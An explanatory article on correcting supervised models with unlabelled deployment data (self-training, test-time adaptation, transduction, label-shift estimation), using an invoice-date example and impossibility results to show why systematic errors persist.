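# Correcting a supervised model with unlabelled deployment data, and why systematic errors remain

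## Unlabelled deployment data and two kinds of error

Supervised learning is the usual way to build a model for a task with known right answers, such as recognising what a photograph shows or reading a number off a form. People collect inputs and attach the correct answer, the label, to each. These labelled examples are the source data. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. People then use the model on new inputs, the deployment data, which have no labels because the model is being used to supply the answers.

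Developers normally freeze a model before they release it. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call this the train-then-infer paradigm. A frozen model does not learn from the inputs it receives after release, but several methods can use the information in them. In self-training, the model labels the inputs and trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were correct. Test-time adaptation changes a trained model with unlabelled deployment data, before or while it answers. A developer can also sample a language model many times on one question and treat the most frequent answer, called the majority answer, as correct. Consistency methods reward a model when its answers to related inputs agree.

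None of these methods checks the model's answers against the truth. They still work, sometimes very well, on mistakes that most of the model's other answers contradict. But they usually fail to correct a mistake the model makes every time, and they can reinforce it.

### From source data to deployment data

Suppose a company in Ohio trains a model on scanned invoices from its American suppliers to find the date on each invoice and return it in a standard form. Later the company takes on a Spanish supplier that bills in the first days of each month. The model now makes two kinds of error. Occasionally a smudge on the scanner glass lands on a digit, and the model returns an 8 where the invoice has a 3. It also reads every Spanish date month-first, so 03/04/2026, which means 3 April, comes out as 4 March.

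The second mistake comes from the source data, where every date with slashes was month-first. The slashes correlated with that reading but did not determine it. Researchers call such a property of the input a spurious feature.

Source data and deployment data each follow a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with correct label y. Good results on held-out source data predict good results in deployment only if the two distributions match. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) classifies mismatches by which part of the distribution changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same, as when the company buys a scanner that produces greyer images. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, for example because most of the invoices now date from December. Under concept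 shift, the correct label for a given input changes.

Whether the Spanish dates are a case of concept shift or covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the model sees only a small crop around the date, the shift is conceptual, because the same marks now have a different meaning. If it sees the whole invoice, the Madrid address shows how to read the date, so the correct answer for that input never changed and the model errs because it doesn't use the address. The distinction matters because Xiao and Snoek report that most test-time adaptation methods address covariate shift.

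### Induction and transduction

Ordinary supervised training is inductive. It uses examples to learn a rule that covers every possible input, then applies that rule to the inputs it receives. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik thought this could mean solving a harder problem than necessary. If the company only needs the dates on the four hundred invoices in today's tray, it doesn't need a rule for all conceivable invoices and would do better to estimate those dates directly, which is called transduction.

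*Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions* (Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston, 1999) adds unlabelled test inputs to ridge regression, a standard method that fits a function while keeping its coefficients small. The test inputs join the training set, with their missing answers treated as unknowns. The method looks for values of these unknowns that give a small average error when each point in the combined set is left out in turn and predicted from the rest. It also keeps the values close to what ridge regression alone would have given. On a dataset of Boston house prices, split at random a hundred times into 481 houses for training and 25 for testing, the transductive method had a lower error than ridge regression alone. Its error also fell as the number of test inputs grew, whereas the size of the test set makes no difference to an inductive method.

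It is less clear that the gain confirms Vapnik's argument. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien's *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) offers two explanations for such gains. Transduction might perform better because it avoids the harder intermediate problem, or simply because it has more inputs. According to the book, there is ample evidence for the second explanation, but no known experiment isolates the first.

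*Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) settled a thirty-year-old version of the question of how much a learner can gain from seeing the inputs in advance. In its setting, a learner answers inputs one at a time and finds out the true label after each answer. Let d be the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case without seeing the inputs in advance. Seeing the whole list of unlabelled inputs first can reduce this number to the order of √d for some families of rules, but never further for any family. A hundred mistakes might thus become a small multiple of ten. However, deployment data rarely comes with the true label after every answer. Chase and colleagues note that in the more common theoretical setting, where the labelled examples are a random sample, transductive learners (those that see the unlabelled inputs in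 advance) need about as much data as ordinary ones.

Learning from unlabelled inputs is decades old. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* traces self-training to a 1965 paper by Scudder and transduction to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974. It credits Merz and colleagues with first using "semi-supervised" for classification with both labelled and unlabelled data, in 1992. Work on adapting deep networks at test time began around 2020.

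### Which data a method may use, and when

Several neighbouring fields use unlabelled inputs, and their names overlap. The practical differences concern what a method has access to and at what moment.

| Setting | Labelled examples | Unlabelled inputs | When the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Source data | None | Before deployment |
| Semi-supervised learning | A few | Many, usually of the same kind | Before deployment |
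| Domain adaptation | Source data | Deployment data | Before deployment, from both together |
| Source-free domain adaptation | None, only the trained model | The whole deployment set | After training, before any answer |
| Test-time adaptation on a batch | None, only the trained model | The one or few inputs at hand | Just before it answers them |
| Online test-time adaptation | None, only the trained model | Each input once, in order of arrival | While it answers |

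The table does not separate transductive semi-supervised methods, which label only the inputs they were given, from inductive ones, which produce a rule for labelling later inputs. Researchers also disagree about the lower rows. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, count source-free domain adaptation as a form of test-time adaptation, while Xiao and Snoek keep the two apart because source-free domain adaptation needs a separate round of training before the model can answer. The broader usage is more useful here because in both cases a finished model changes in response to unlabelled inputs.

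Methods for correcting a model with unlabelled deployment data are often designed for cases where the source data is unavailable. Liang and colleagues mention medical records, which a hospital may be unable to share for privacy reasons even when it is allowed to share the model trained on them.

Niu and colleagues give an even wider definition, in which some part of the deployed system, such as its parameters or an external memory, changes according to an update rule. The rule uses the test inputs and any feedback from users, tools or the environment. The feedback may be empty, and problems arise in this case because the update can use only the inputs and the model's own responses.

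### Why the scores are hard to compare

An experimenter needs labels to measure whether adaptation helps. Normally, the experimenter takes a labelled test set, gives the method only the inputs, lets it adapt and answer, and then uses the labels to count the mistakes. This matches deployment, where the company has the scans before it needs the dates but does not have the answers. Adapting to the test inputs is therefore legitimate, although it can look like cheating to anyone trained never to touch the test set.

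People disagree about whether it is fair to train a model on the unlabelled texts it will be tested on. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) quotes a standard statistics textbook's view that a preliminary step gives no unfair advantage if it ignores the labels. It also cites a research group that discounted a rival's record because the rival had trained word representations on the test texts. Dubey tested this on 25 text classification tasks with two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. One copy of each model first trained on unlabelled texts from the test set, another on the same number of unlabelled texts from the same source but outside the test set, and a third on neither. All copies then learned the task from 50 or 100 labelled examples. Compared with training on neither, training on outside texts raised average accuracy by 2 to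 6 percentage points. Using the test set's own texts instead of outside texts changed the average by less than half a point, sometimes up and sometimes down. So the benefit came from training on the right kind of text, which did not have to come from the test set.

That result is reassuring for methods that still answer each input separately after training, but it does not carry over to methods that answer a whole set jointly. In *Beyond Full-Context Accuracy*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that match a recording of brain activity to the picture a person was looking at, out of 200 candidates. They froze the models and changed only the final matching step. One model got 13.70% right when it handled each recording alone. Using an algorithm to assign all 200 recordings to the 200 pictures at once raised the same model's accuracy to 34.10%. Joint scores also depend partly on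 how many inputs are matched together. With a second model, joint assignment reached 40.15% with 200 recordings but only 22.02% with 25, while one-by-one matching stayed at 20.05% throughout.

The make-up of the test set can also make a method look better than it is. In few-shot learning, a model gets a handful of labelled examples of new classes and must then sort a set of unlabelled ones. Transductive methods have scored up to 10% higher than inductive methods on this task, but Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* that the standard benchmarks put exactly the same number of examples of each class into every test. Several leading methods assumed this balance, which amounts to having advance information about the labels. When the researchers drew the class proportions at random, the accuracy of one of the best methods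 fell by 18 to 20%, and some transductive methods scored below the inductive ones.

For these reasons, a score after adaptation and the score of a fixed model measure different things, even on the same test set. *Iterative label cleaning for transductive and semi-supervised few-shot learning* (2020) lists published comparisons that ignore this difference and calls them unfair. A fairly simple remedy is to tell readers what unlabelled data the method uses. *Test-Time Prototype Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026), for instance, presents a method that needs a pool of 100 unlabelled images from the place of use, and treats a comparison with fixed models as fair as long as readers know about the pool.

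### Confidence and entropy

Most classifiers return more than a single answer. They spread a total probability of 1 over the possible classes, and the highest of these predicted probabilities is the model's confidence. Entropy summarises the whole spread in one number. For three classes it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃),

and for more classes the sum simply has more terms. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when each class has a third.

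For the smudged digit, the model might give probability 0.45 to a 3, which is correct, 0.40 to an 8 and 0.15 to a 9. The entropy is then 0.359 + 0.367 + 0.285 ≈ 1.01, close to the maximum. For a date from the Spanish supplier, it might give 0.96 to month-first, which is wrong, 0.03 to day-first and 0.01 to "not a date". The entropy is then 0.039 + 0.105 + 0.046 = 0.19. Entropy is lower for the date, even though the model gets the date wrong and the digit right, because the formula uses only the predicted probabilities and not the true label.

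### Sporadic and systematic errors

A wrong answer is a sporadic error if it disagrees with the model's answers on most repeated samples, altered copies of the input or similar inputs, and a systematic error if it agrees with most of them.

If the company samples an answer from the model's probabilities for the smudged digit, it gets a wrong digit more than half the time. Over a hundred samples, however, the 3 will probably get the most votes, around 45 to 40 for the 8. These errors are sporadic, and a vote removes them. The error on the Spanish date is systematic. The model wrongly reads the month first in about 96 of a hundred samples. Brightening the scan or tilting it by a degree doesn't change the reading, and next month's invoice from the same supplier produces the same mistake.

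Whether an error is systematic or sporadic depends on which readings are compared. A heavier smudge that closes the gaps in the 3 might make 8 the model's most likely reading of that scan. For a method that only draws repeated samples from that one scan, the error is then systematic, and voting will confirm it. If somebody wipes the glass and scans the invoice again, most of the new copies are read as 3, and relative to those the error is sporadic. A suitable comparison might expose even the date error. Suppose the company adds a second Spanish supplier, which bills at the end of the month and writes 28/04/2026. Only the day-first reading gives a valid date. A method that compared the order of day and month across all Spanish invoices could then find a conflict between the model's readings, provided it had some reason to group the invoices by country.

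*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) provides direct evidence that the pattern of errors matters, not only their number. A small model learned to add numbers of up to 10 digits from correct examples, then trained for eight rounds on its own answers to problems of 11 to 18 digits. For the next step, 19-digit problems, the experimenters replaced some of the labels with random ones. The model still did well with up to 80% of the training data corrupted. But with the same amount of data and training, models that learned from self-generated answers performed worse than models that learned from randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy. A plausible reason is that no single wrong pattern recurs often enough among random errors to be learned, whereas a model's own errors tend to follow a rule, and training readily picks up rules.

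## What unlabelled inputs can and cannot reveal

Some mistakes remain under every method that learns from unlabelled data, because the data fits more than one set of correct answers. The proof compares two cases in which the unlabelled data is the same but the correct answers differ.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

The Spanish invoice marked 03/04/2026 could come from either of two worlds. In world A, the supplier writes the day first, so the correct answer is 3 April. In world B, the supplier uses American accounting software that writes the month first, so the correct answer is 4 March. In both worlds, the company has the same labelled American invoices and the same Spanish scans, pixel for pixel.

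Suppose the company applies a procedure that uses only this data, such as self-training, a vote or a method that nobody has invented yet. Because the data is the same in both worlds, the procedure gives the same answers in both (or, if it uses random numbers, the same answers with the same probabilities). But 4 March is wrong in world A, 3 April is wrong in world B, and any other date is wrong in both. If the procedure gets 70 of a hundred such invoices right in one world, it gets at most 30 right in the other. The two error rates add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

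More scans or more American invoices don't change this, because they would be the same in both worlds. The company needs either a label for one of the Spanish dates or a reason to think one world is more likely. A clerk who knows how Spaniards usually write dates has such a reason and will usually be right. Adaptation can therefore work in practice, but its success depends on an assumption about the labels that unlabelled data cannot confirm when both worlds would produce the same inputs.

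In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) quantify how much such background knowledge helps. They give each possible world a prior probability and update it on the labelled source data and the unlabelled deployment data. They prove that the remaining uncertainty about the deployment labels sets a lower limit on the average error of any learner. The best strategy is to give each input its most probable label. If day-first worlds have a total probability of 95% after the update, the company should read every ambiguous Spanish date day-first and expect to be wrong 5% of the time.

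### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) turned the two-worlds argument into theorems about assumptions researchers commonly make. One is covariate shift, where the correct label for any given input stays the same. Another is that source and deployment inputs have similar distributions. A third is that some single rule available to the learner has low error on both source and deployment data.

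Assuming covariate shift and either similar inputs or a single good rule is not enough to guarantee low error. For each pair of assumptions, Ben-David and colleagues construct source and deployment inputs on which any learner can fail. However much data the learner gets, some labelling that satisfies the assumptions gives it an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

The construction for similar inputs uses numbered, evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source data, all with label 0, and the even-numbered points are the deployment data. If the points are close together, every stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each set, so the two distributions are almost the same by the measure the theorem uses. Yet the even-numbered points could all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the learner cannot tell which. Covariate shift holds in both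 cases because the sets share no inputs, so no input can have conflicting labels.

This is also why covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it sounds. It restricts labels only for inputs that occur in both the source and deployment data, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that such overlap is unlikely when there are far more possible inputs than examples. For example, no scan in the American source data has a Madrid address on it, so the assumption doesn't restrict the labels of scans that do.

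If the source and deployment inputs are similar and one rule works well on both, training on the source data alone is enough. But the company can't check whether such a rule exists without deployment labels.

The theorems do not rule out methods that often work, but the same method can do great harm in other cases. Re-weighting, a common remedy for covariate shift, gives more weight in training to source examples that resemble the deployment inputs. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the source label is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The learner can only choose a cut-off, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the source data is 0.7, which is wrong only for inputs above 0.9. Suppose also that all deployment inputs are above 0.9. If they keep the label 1, the learner gets every one wrong without re-weighting and every one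 right with it. If their label has changed to 0, the results are reversed, even though the learner receives the same data in both cases.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings where most of this data can be unlabelled deployment inputs, so these inputs provably help.

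### The saving when nothing ties labels to inputs

Unlabelled data may help little even when source and deployment data come from the same distribution. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) compared a learner that has only labelled examples with one that also knows the exact distribution of the inputs, which is more than any finite set of unlabelled examples can provide.

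In the simplest task that Ben-David, Lu and Pál study, the learner has to find a cut-off on a line. Let ε be the permitted error and δ the probability that the learner exceeds it. A learner with only labelled examples needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε of them, while one that also knows the distribution of the inputs needs at most (ln(1/δ) + ln 2)/(2ε). For a permitted error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, these bounds are about 300 and 185 examples. The saving approaches a factor of 2 as δ shrinks, and they prove that for small errors no method can do noticeably better.

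Knowing the input distribution helps because the labelled examples leave a gap between the highest input with label 1 and the lowest with label 0. The learner can put the cut-off where half of the gap's probability lies on each side, which halves the worst possible error.

Visible clusters in the inputs do not by themselves make the task easier. Stretching and squeezing the line can make any smooth distribution of inputs uniform. The correct cut-off moves with the inputs, so the task is exactly as hard as before. Clusters help only when there is some reason to expect the labels to follow them.

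Ben-David, Lu and Pál conjectured that the saving in labels is at most a constant factor for every family of rules. Later work found that the saving depends heavily on the family. In *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, Golovnev, Pal and Szorenyi (2019) studied inputs made of n yes-or-no features, where the label is a copy of one unknown feature. Knowing the input distribution then reduces the number of labels needed by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n, but it gives no reduction for the family that contains every possible labelling.

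Other researchers reached more optimistic conclusions, partly because they compared different things. In *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019), Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues found that some proofs gave the learner the exact input distribution, and others changed the set of problems as the samples grew. They required a fixed set of problems and a finite unlabelled sample. Even so, they constructed problems where unlabelled data makes the excess error (the error above the best achievable) fall in proportion to 1/ℓ instead of 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of labelled examples. Multiplying the labelled examples by 100 then divides the excess error by about 100 instead of 10.

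### Clusters and boundaries in sparse regions

The most popular way to link labels to inputs is the cluster assumption, which is that inputs in the same cluster share a label. The closely related low-density assumption is that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few inputs. Both rule out labels that change in the middle of a dense group, so if a thousand inputs fall into two well-separated groups, one correct label in each group determines the other 998.

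Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, worked out when this gives an advantage over labelled data alone. The gap between clusters must be wide enough to show up in the unlabelled inputs but too narrow to show up in the labelled ones. Göpfert and colleagues summarise the condition as a gap width between roughly u^(−1/d) and ℓ^(−1/d), for u unlabelled and ℓ labelled examples with d features each. With 100 labelled examples, 10,000 unlabelled ones and two features that each run from 0 to 1, the gap must be between about 0.01 and 0.1 wide. If the gap is wider, the labelled examples are enough on their own.

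Besides clusters, the position of the inputs can also link them to their labels. In an example by Dong and colleagues, the class boundary is a straight line that passes through a fixed point and always through the middle of the deployment inputs. The position of those inputs therefore gives the slope of the line, and a labelled source example shows which class is on which side. The best learner makes no errors, even though the source and deployment inputs don't overlap and standard measures of the distance between them suggest that the task is very hard or impossible.

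Even a slight error in the cluster assumption can lead to a poorly placed boundary. Ben-David, Lu and Pál consider a seemingly favourable case, in which the inputs of two classes each follow a bell curve. If the curves have the same width and their centres are two standard deviations apart, they merge into a single hump. The best boundary is then at the densest point, where a method that looks for sparse regions would not put it. If one curve is wider than the other, there can be a dip between them, but away from the best boundary. In one such case, a boundary at the bottom of the dip causes about a quarter more errors than the best boundary, and with less regular shapes it can cause twice as many. Ben-David, Lu and Pál add that nobody has a reliable way to check such assumptions on a given problem.

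For the invoices, the result depends on what counts as similar. If the company groups dates by how they look, 03/04 from Madrid belongs with 03/04 from Ohio, and the cluster assumption wrongly gives the Madrid date the Ohio reading. If it groups whole invoices by the supplier's country, the Spanish ones form a separate cluster. The assumption then implies that they all use the same day and month order, but the company can't infer which order from the assumption without a label in that cluster.

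### Changed class proportions

Some systematic errors can be detected from unlabelled data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. The model is the same, so the patients must have changed. The true share with pneumonia may well be above 5%, because the model learned from data in which it was rare and tends to predict "healthy" when the image is unclear.

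The true share can be calculated. Take a less accurate model that, on labelled source data, flags 90% of the patients who have pneumonia and 20% of those who don't. In the clinic it flags 34% of all patients. If s is the share who are really ill, then

0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.34, so s = (0.34 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.20.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the model flags 180 of them and 160 of the 800 healthy patients, for a total of 340. With more than two classes, calculating the size of each class from the model's answers means solving a system of linear equations, one for each class. The model can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its answers depend on the true class in a way that makes the equations solvable. If it flagged half of the ill and half of the healthy, it would flag 50% of patients in every clinic, however many were ill, and the calculation would fail.

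The new share also changes what each answer means. Suppose half of the patients in the source data had pneumonia. A flagged patient there had an 82% chance of being ill, but in the clinic the chance is only 180/340, or 53%. Lipton and colleagues correct the model by retraining it on the source data, with each example weighted by its class's new share divided by its old share. Here the weights are 0.4 for ill patients and 1.6 for healthy ones. Multiplying the model's predicted probabilities by the same weights, then rescaling them to add up to 1, also gives 53%.

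Ziegler and Czyż (2019) prove in *Unsupervised Recalibration* that, with two classes, averaging the predicted probabilities instead of solving the equation underestimates the change in class shares. In the example, the model gives flagged patients an 82% chance of illness and the others 11%. The average over all the clinic's patients is 35%, about halfway between the old share of 50% and the true 20%.

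This calculation depends on the label-shift assumption that ill and healthy patients each produce the same kinds of X-ray as before. The rates of 90% and 20% still apply in the clinic only if that is true. If a new X-ray machine raises the false-positive rate to 30%, a flag rate of 34% means that fewer than 7% of patients are ill, but the calculation still gives 20%.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check, which is to re-weight the source inputs to the estimated class proportions and see whether they then resemble the deployment inputs. This can detect the effect of a new machine, but not a change in the correct labels that leaves the inputs looking the same. Sometimes the assumption is already known to be false. *What is relaxed label shift?* describes a search for gravitational lenses, massive objects such as galaxies that bend the light of something more distant. The model is trained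 on plentiful simulated lenses, but real ones are rare and look somewhat different, so both the class proportions and the appearance of the lenses change.

### Independent views of the same input

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, estimate a model's error on unlabelled deployment data, even if that data is very different from the source data. They assume that each input splits into three parts, called views, which are independent given the label, meaning that once the label is known, one view carries no further information about the others.

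A simplified case shows why this works. Three classifiers each use one view to choose between two classes, and each is equally accurate on both classes. A classifier's advantage is its accuracy minus its error rate, so 90% accuracy gives an advantage of 0.8. If two classifiers make their errors independently, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree is the product of their advantages. If the first and second agree on 74% of inputs, the first and third on 70%, and the second and third on 65%, the three products are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The square of the first classifier's advantage is therefore 0.48 × 0.40/0.30 = 0.64, so its advantage is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The other two have accuracies of 80% and 75%.

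Two views would not be enough. A single product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%.

Even with three views, the square root of 0.64 could be −0.8 rather than 0.8. Classifiers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would agree with one another exactly as often as classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75%, so the agreement rates again fit two opposite sets of labels. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a digit classifier applied to data in which the meanings of 0 and 1 have been swapped, which nobody could detect from the images. To exclude this possibility, they assume that the starting model matches the true classes better than it matches any rearrangement of them.

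Their full method handles more classes and uses the model's scores as well as its final answers. They tested it on images that combined the pixels of three different pictures of the same digit, which made the views independent by design. They then dimmed the test images by varying amounts, and the estimated error stayed close to the true error throughout. A model retrained with the method did much better than the original under heavy dimming but slightly worse under light dimming, probably because the samples were limited.

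Real views are rarely so independent. Three classifiers might read the invoice date, the delivery date and the due date on the same Spanish invoice. If all three learned from American invoices, they will all take the first number as the month and agree every time, and the calculation will put their accuracy at 100%. Steinhardt and Liang call independence the most restrictive part of their approach. They offer a remedy for some cases, such as when people write a 4 in two different ways, where the views only need to be independent given the style of the digit. They leave open how much dependence the method can tolerate in general.

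### Hard constraints

A date such as 25/04/2026 cannot be month-first, and the company can tell this without a label. The same is true of 221 of the 365 days in 2026 when they are written day-first. On another 12, such as 4 April, both readings give the same date. On the remaining 132, the two readings give different valid dates, and the company cannot tell from the date alone which is correct.

To use 25/04 to interpret 03/04, the company has to assume that both dates are written in the same order. This is reasonable when they come from the same supplier. But the Spanish supplier that bills early in the month never prints a date that would be impossible with the month first, so the evidence has to come from the one that bills at the end of the month. That requires the stronger assumption that both suppliers follow the same custom.

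Arrival times can also rule out some readings of a date. An invoice marked 05/02/2026 that arrived on 9 February can't be from 2 May, unless the supplier dates its invoices ahead.

Ben-David, Lu and Pál discuss Maria-Florina Balcan and Avrim Blum's general framework, which fits this kind of reasoning. The learner scores each candidate rule by how compatible it is with the unlabelled inputs and discards rules with low scores. For example, the rule "every date is month-first" gets a low score if it implies a 25th month. With fewer rules left, the learner needs fewer labels to choose among them. But a false assumption about compatibility can also remove the correct rule. If no remaining rule is close to the correct one, the error stays above a fixed level however many labelled examples the learner then receives.

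A country-wide rule for Spain would make the model misread every invoice from the Madrid branch of an American firm that writes its dates month-first, even though the model used to read those invoices correctly. Sporadic errors can cause the same damage if a single impossible date is enough to change the rule. A smudge that turns an American 12/04 into 22/04 looks like proof that the supplier writes the day first, so the company should wait for several impossible dates before it changes how it reads a supplier's invoices.

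## Self-training on the model's own labels

Self-training, in which a model trains on its own pseudo-labels, usually runs as a loop:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict a label for every unlabelled input.
3. Keep the predictions whose confidence is above a threshold, and treat them as pseudo-labels.
4. Train again on the labelled examples and the pseudo-labelled inputs together, then go back to step 2.

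The teacher model supplies the pseudo-labels, and the student model trains on them. They can be the same network at different times, or the student can start afresh. *PerSPL* (2026) applies this loop to reward models, which predict which of two answers a person will prefer. The first round uses only human-labelled comparisons. Later rounds add pseudo-labels, and each new student starts from random parameters.

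A hard pseudo-label is the teacher's most likely class, and a soft one keeps all the predicted probabilities. For the smudged digit on the invoice, the hard label is 3, while the soft label also includes the almost equal probability of an 8. With a hard label, training usually minimises −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives to that label. This pushes p towards 1, so the model becomes more confident in the answer it already preferred. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly. Training a model on its own soft labels for the same inputs therefore doesn't change it, unless the teacher and student differ in some other way.

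The confidence threshold is meant to keep out wrong labels. But a threshold of 0.95 can discard a smudged digit that the model would have labelled correctly and keep a Spanish date that the model wrongly reads month-first with a confidence of 0.96. Retraining on that hard label raises the model's confidence in the wrong reading further, so the date passes the threshold more easily in the next round.

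*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses the term "confirmation bias" for a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. Its remedies are soft labels, training on blends of two inputs and their labels, and a minimum number of correctly labelled examples in every batch. The labelled examples help most where they contradict the network's mistake. If the mistake is reading every date month-first, American invoices don't contradict it, however many are in the batch, because their dates are written month-first.

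### Training on altered copies

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, made the student's task harder than the teacher's. Their method makes two copies of each unlabelled image. One is only slightly altered, by flipping it or shifting it by up to an eighth of its width or height. The other is heavily distorted. If the model gives some class a probability of at least 0.95 on the first copy, that class becomes the hard label ŷ, and the model trains to minimise

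−ln p(ŷ | distorted copy).

Images below the threshold add nothing to the loss. Few images pass it early in training and more pass later, so the model trains on the easy ones first.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.1% with 250 labelled images, compared with 49.8% for plain pseudo-labelling. With 4,000 labelled images, the rates were 4.3% and 16.1%.

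Whoever chooses the alterations adds knowledge that the unlabelled images do not contain, such as that a mirrored cat is still a cat. Sohn and colleagues flipped the images in every dataset except one of house numbers, where a mirrored digit may not be a digit. Training on altered copies corrects the model when it recognises the cat in the clear copy but misses it in the distorted one. It can't help with the Spanish date, because the model also reads the month first in the clear scan, and that reading becomes the label for the distorted one.

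These benchmarks also draw the labelled and unlabelled images from the same source. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Semi-Supervised Learning via Self-Supervised Feature Adaptation* that when the sources differ, the early model produces many wrong pseudo-labels. Before each labelling step, they adjust the network's feature extractor with one training step on an auxiliary task that needs no labels. They then label the inputs with the adjusted network and discard the adjustment. Their analysis suggests that this helps when a step that improves the auxiliary task also improves the main one. Learning to tell which way up a Spanish invoice is might well help the model read faint digits, but it probably wouldn't teach it whether the day or the month comes first.

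### Why a student can be more accurate than its teacher

A student model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from if it cannot reproduce all of their mistakes. Suppose the company labels a few Spanish invoices and trains a classifier to decide whether the day or the month comes first in an invoice's date. The classifier then labels 110 more invoices. The supplier that bills at the end of the month sent 100 of them, and the one that bills at the start sent 10. The day comes first in all 110. Invoices from the same supplier look alike, and the student has to give similar invoices the same answer.

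For the larger group, "day first" agrees with 80 of the teacher's 100 labels, so the student fits them best by giving that answer to all 100. For the smaller group, "month first" agrees with 6 of the 10 labels, so the student gives that answer to all 10.

| Supplier | Invoices | Teacher correct | Student correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills at the end of the month | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Bills at the start of the month | 10 | 4 | 0 |
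| Both | 110 | 84 (76%) | 100 (91%) |

The teacher's 20 mistakes in the larger group were sporadic, but its 6 in the smaller group were systematic, and smoothing spread them to the other 4 examples in that group. Overall accuracy still rose by 15 percentage points, so the retraining would look successful to anyone who checked only the average.

If the second supplier also sends 100 invoices and the teacher is right on 40 of them, the same procedure lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%. The company can't detect the drop from the student's answers, because they are unanimous within each group whether accuracy rises or falls.

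Self-training is much more likely to help when the wrong labels are scattered at random. If each label is wrong independently with the same probability below one half, a large group of labels is very unlikely to have a wrong majority. This kind of noise arises when people deliberately flip some labels to protect privacy. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under such noise, retraining a simple classifier on its own hard labels improves it when the noise is heavy and the amount of data lies in a certain range. In one of the paper's simulations, accuracy rose from 89% to 97.67% when the two classes were far apart, but did not improve when they were close together. The first model's predictions corrected many of the flipped labels far from the boundary between the classes, but were less reliable near it.

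*Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the best way to combine a model's prediction with the noisy label in the training data. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped, so a label is four times as likely to be right as wrong. The model's prediction alone makes "day first" nine times as likely as "month first", but the given label is "month first". The combined odds are 9 to 4 in favour of "day first", a probability of 69%, and the next round of training uses that probability as its target.

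Dividing 9 by 4 is valid because the flips are random and don't depend on the kind of invoice. A teacher's mistakes tend to follow a rule, so results about random noise don't apply to pseudo-labels on deployment data.

### The expansion theorem

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved when a student corrects a teacher whose mistakes are not random. They count two inputs as neighbours if the sets of their altered copies, including anything very close to those copies, overlap. Their theorem has two main conditions:

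- **Expansion.** Take any set of inputs from one class that is no larger than the share of that class the teacher gets wrong. The set together with its neighbours must make up more than three times as much of the class. The teacher must also be wrong on less than a third of every class.
- **Separation.** Altering an input almost never changes its correct label. Let μ be an upper limit on the share of inputs for which it can.

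The student minimises a weighted sum of two quantities, its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and the share of inputs on which its answer changes when the input is altered. If e is the teacher's error rate, the student's is at most

2e/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1).

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the teacher's highest error rate in any class. For a teacher that is wrong on 10% of each class, with an expansion factor of 6 and μ = 0.1%, the limit is 4% + 0.24%, or about 4.2%.

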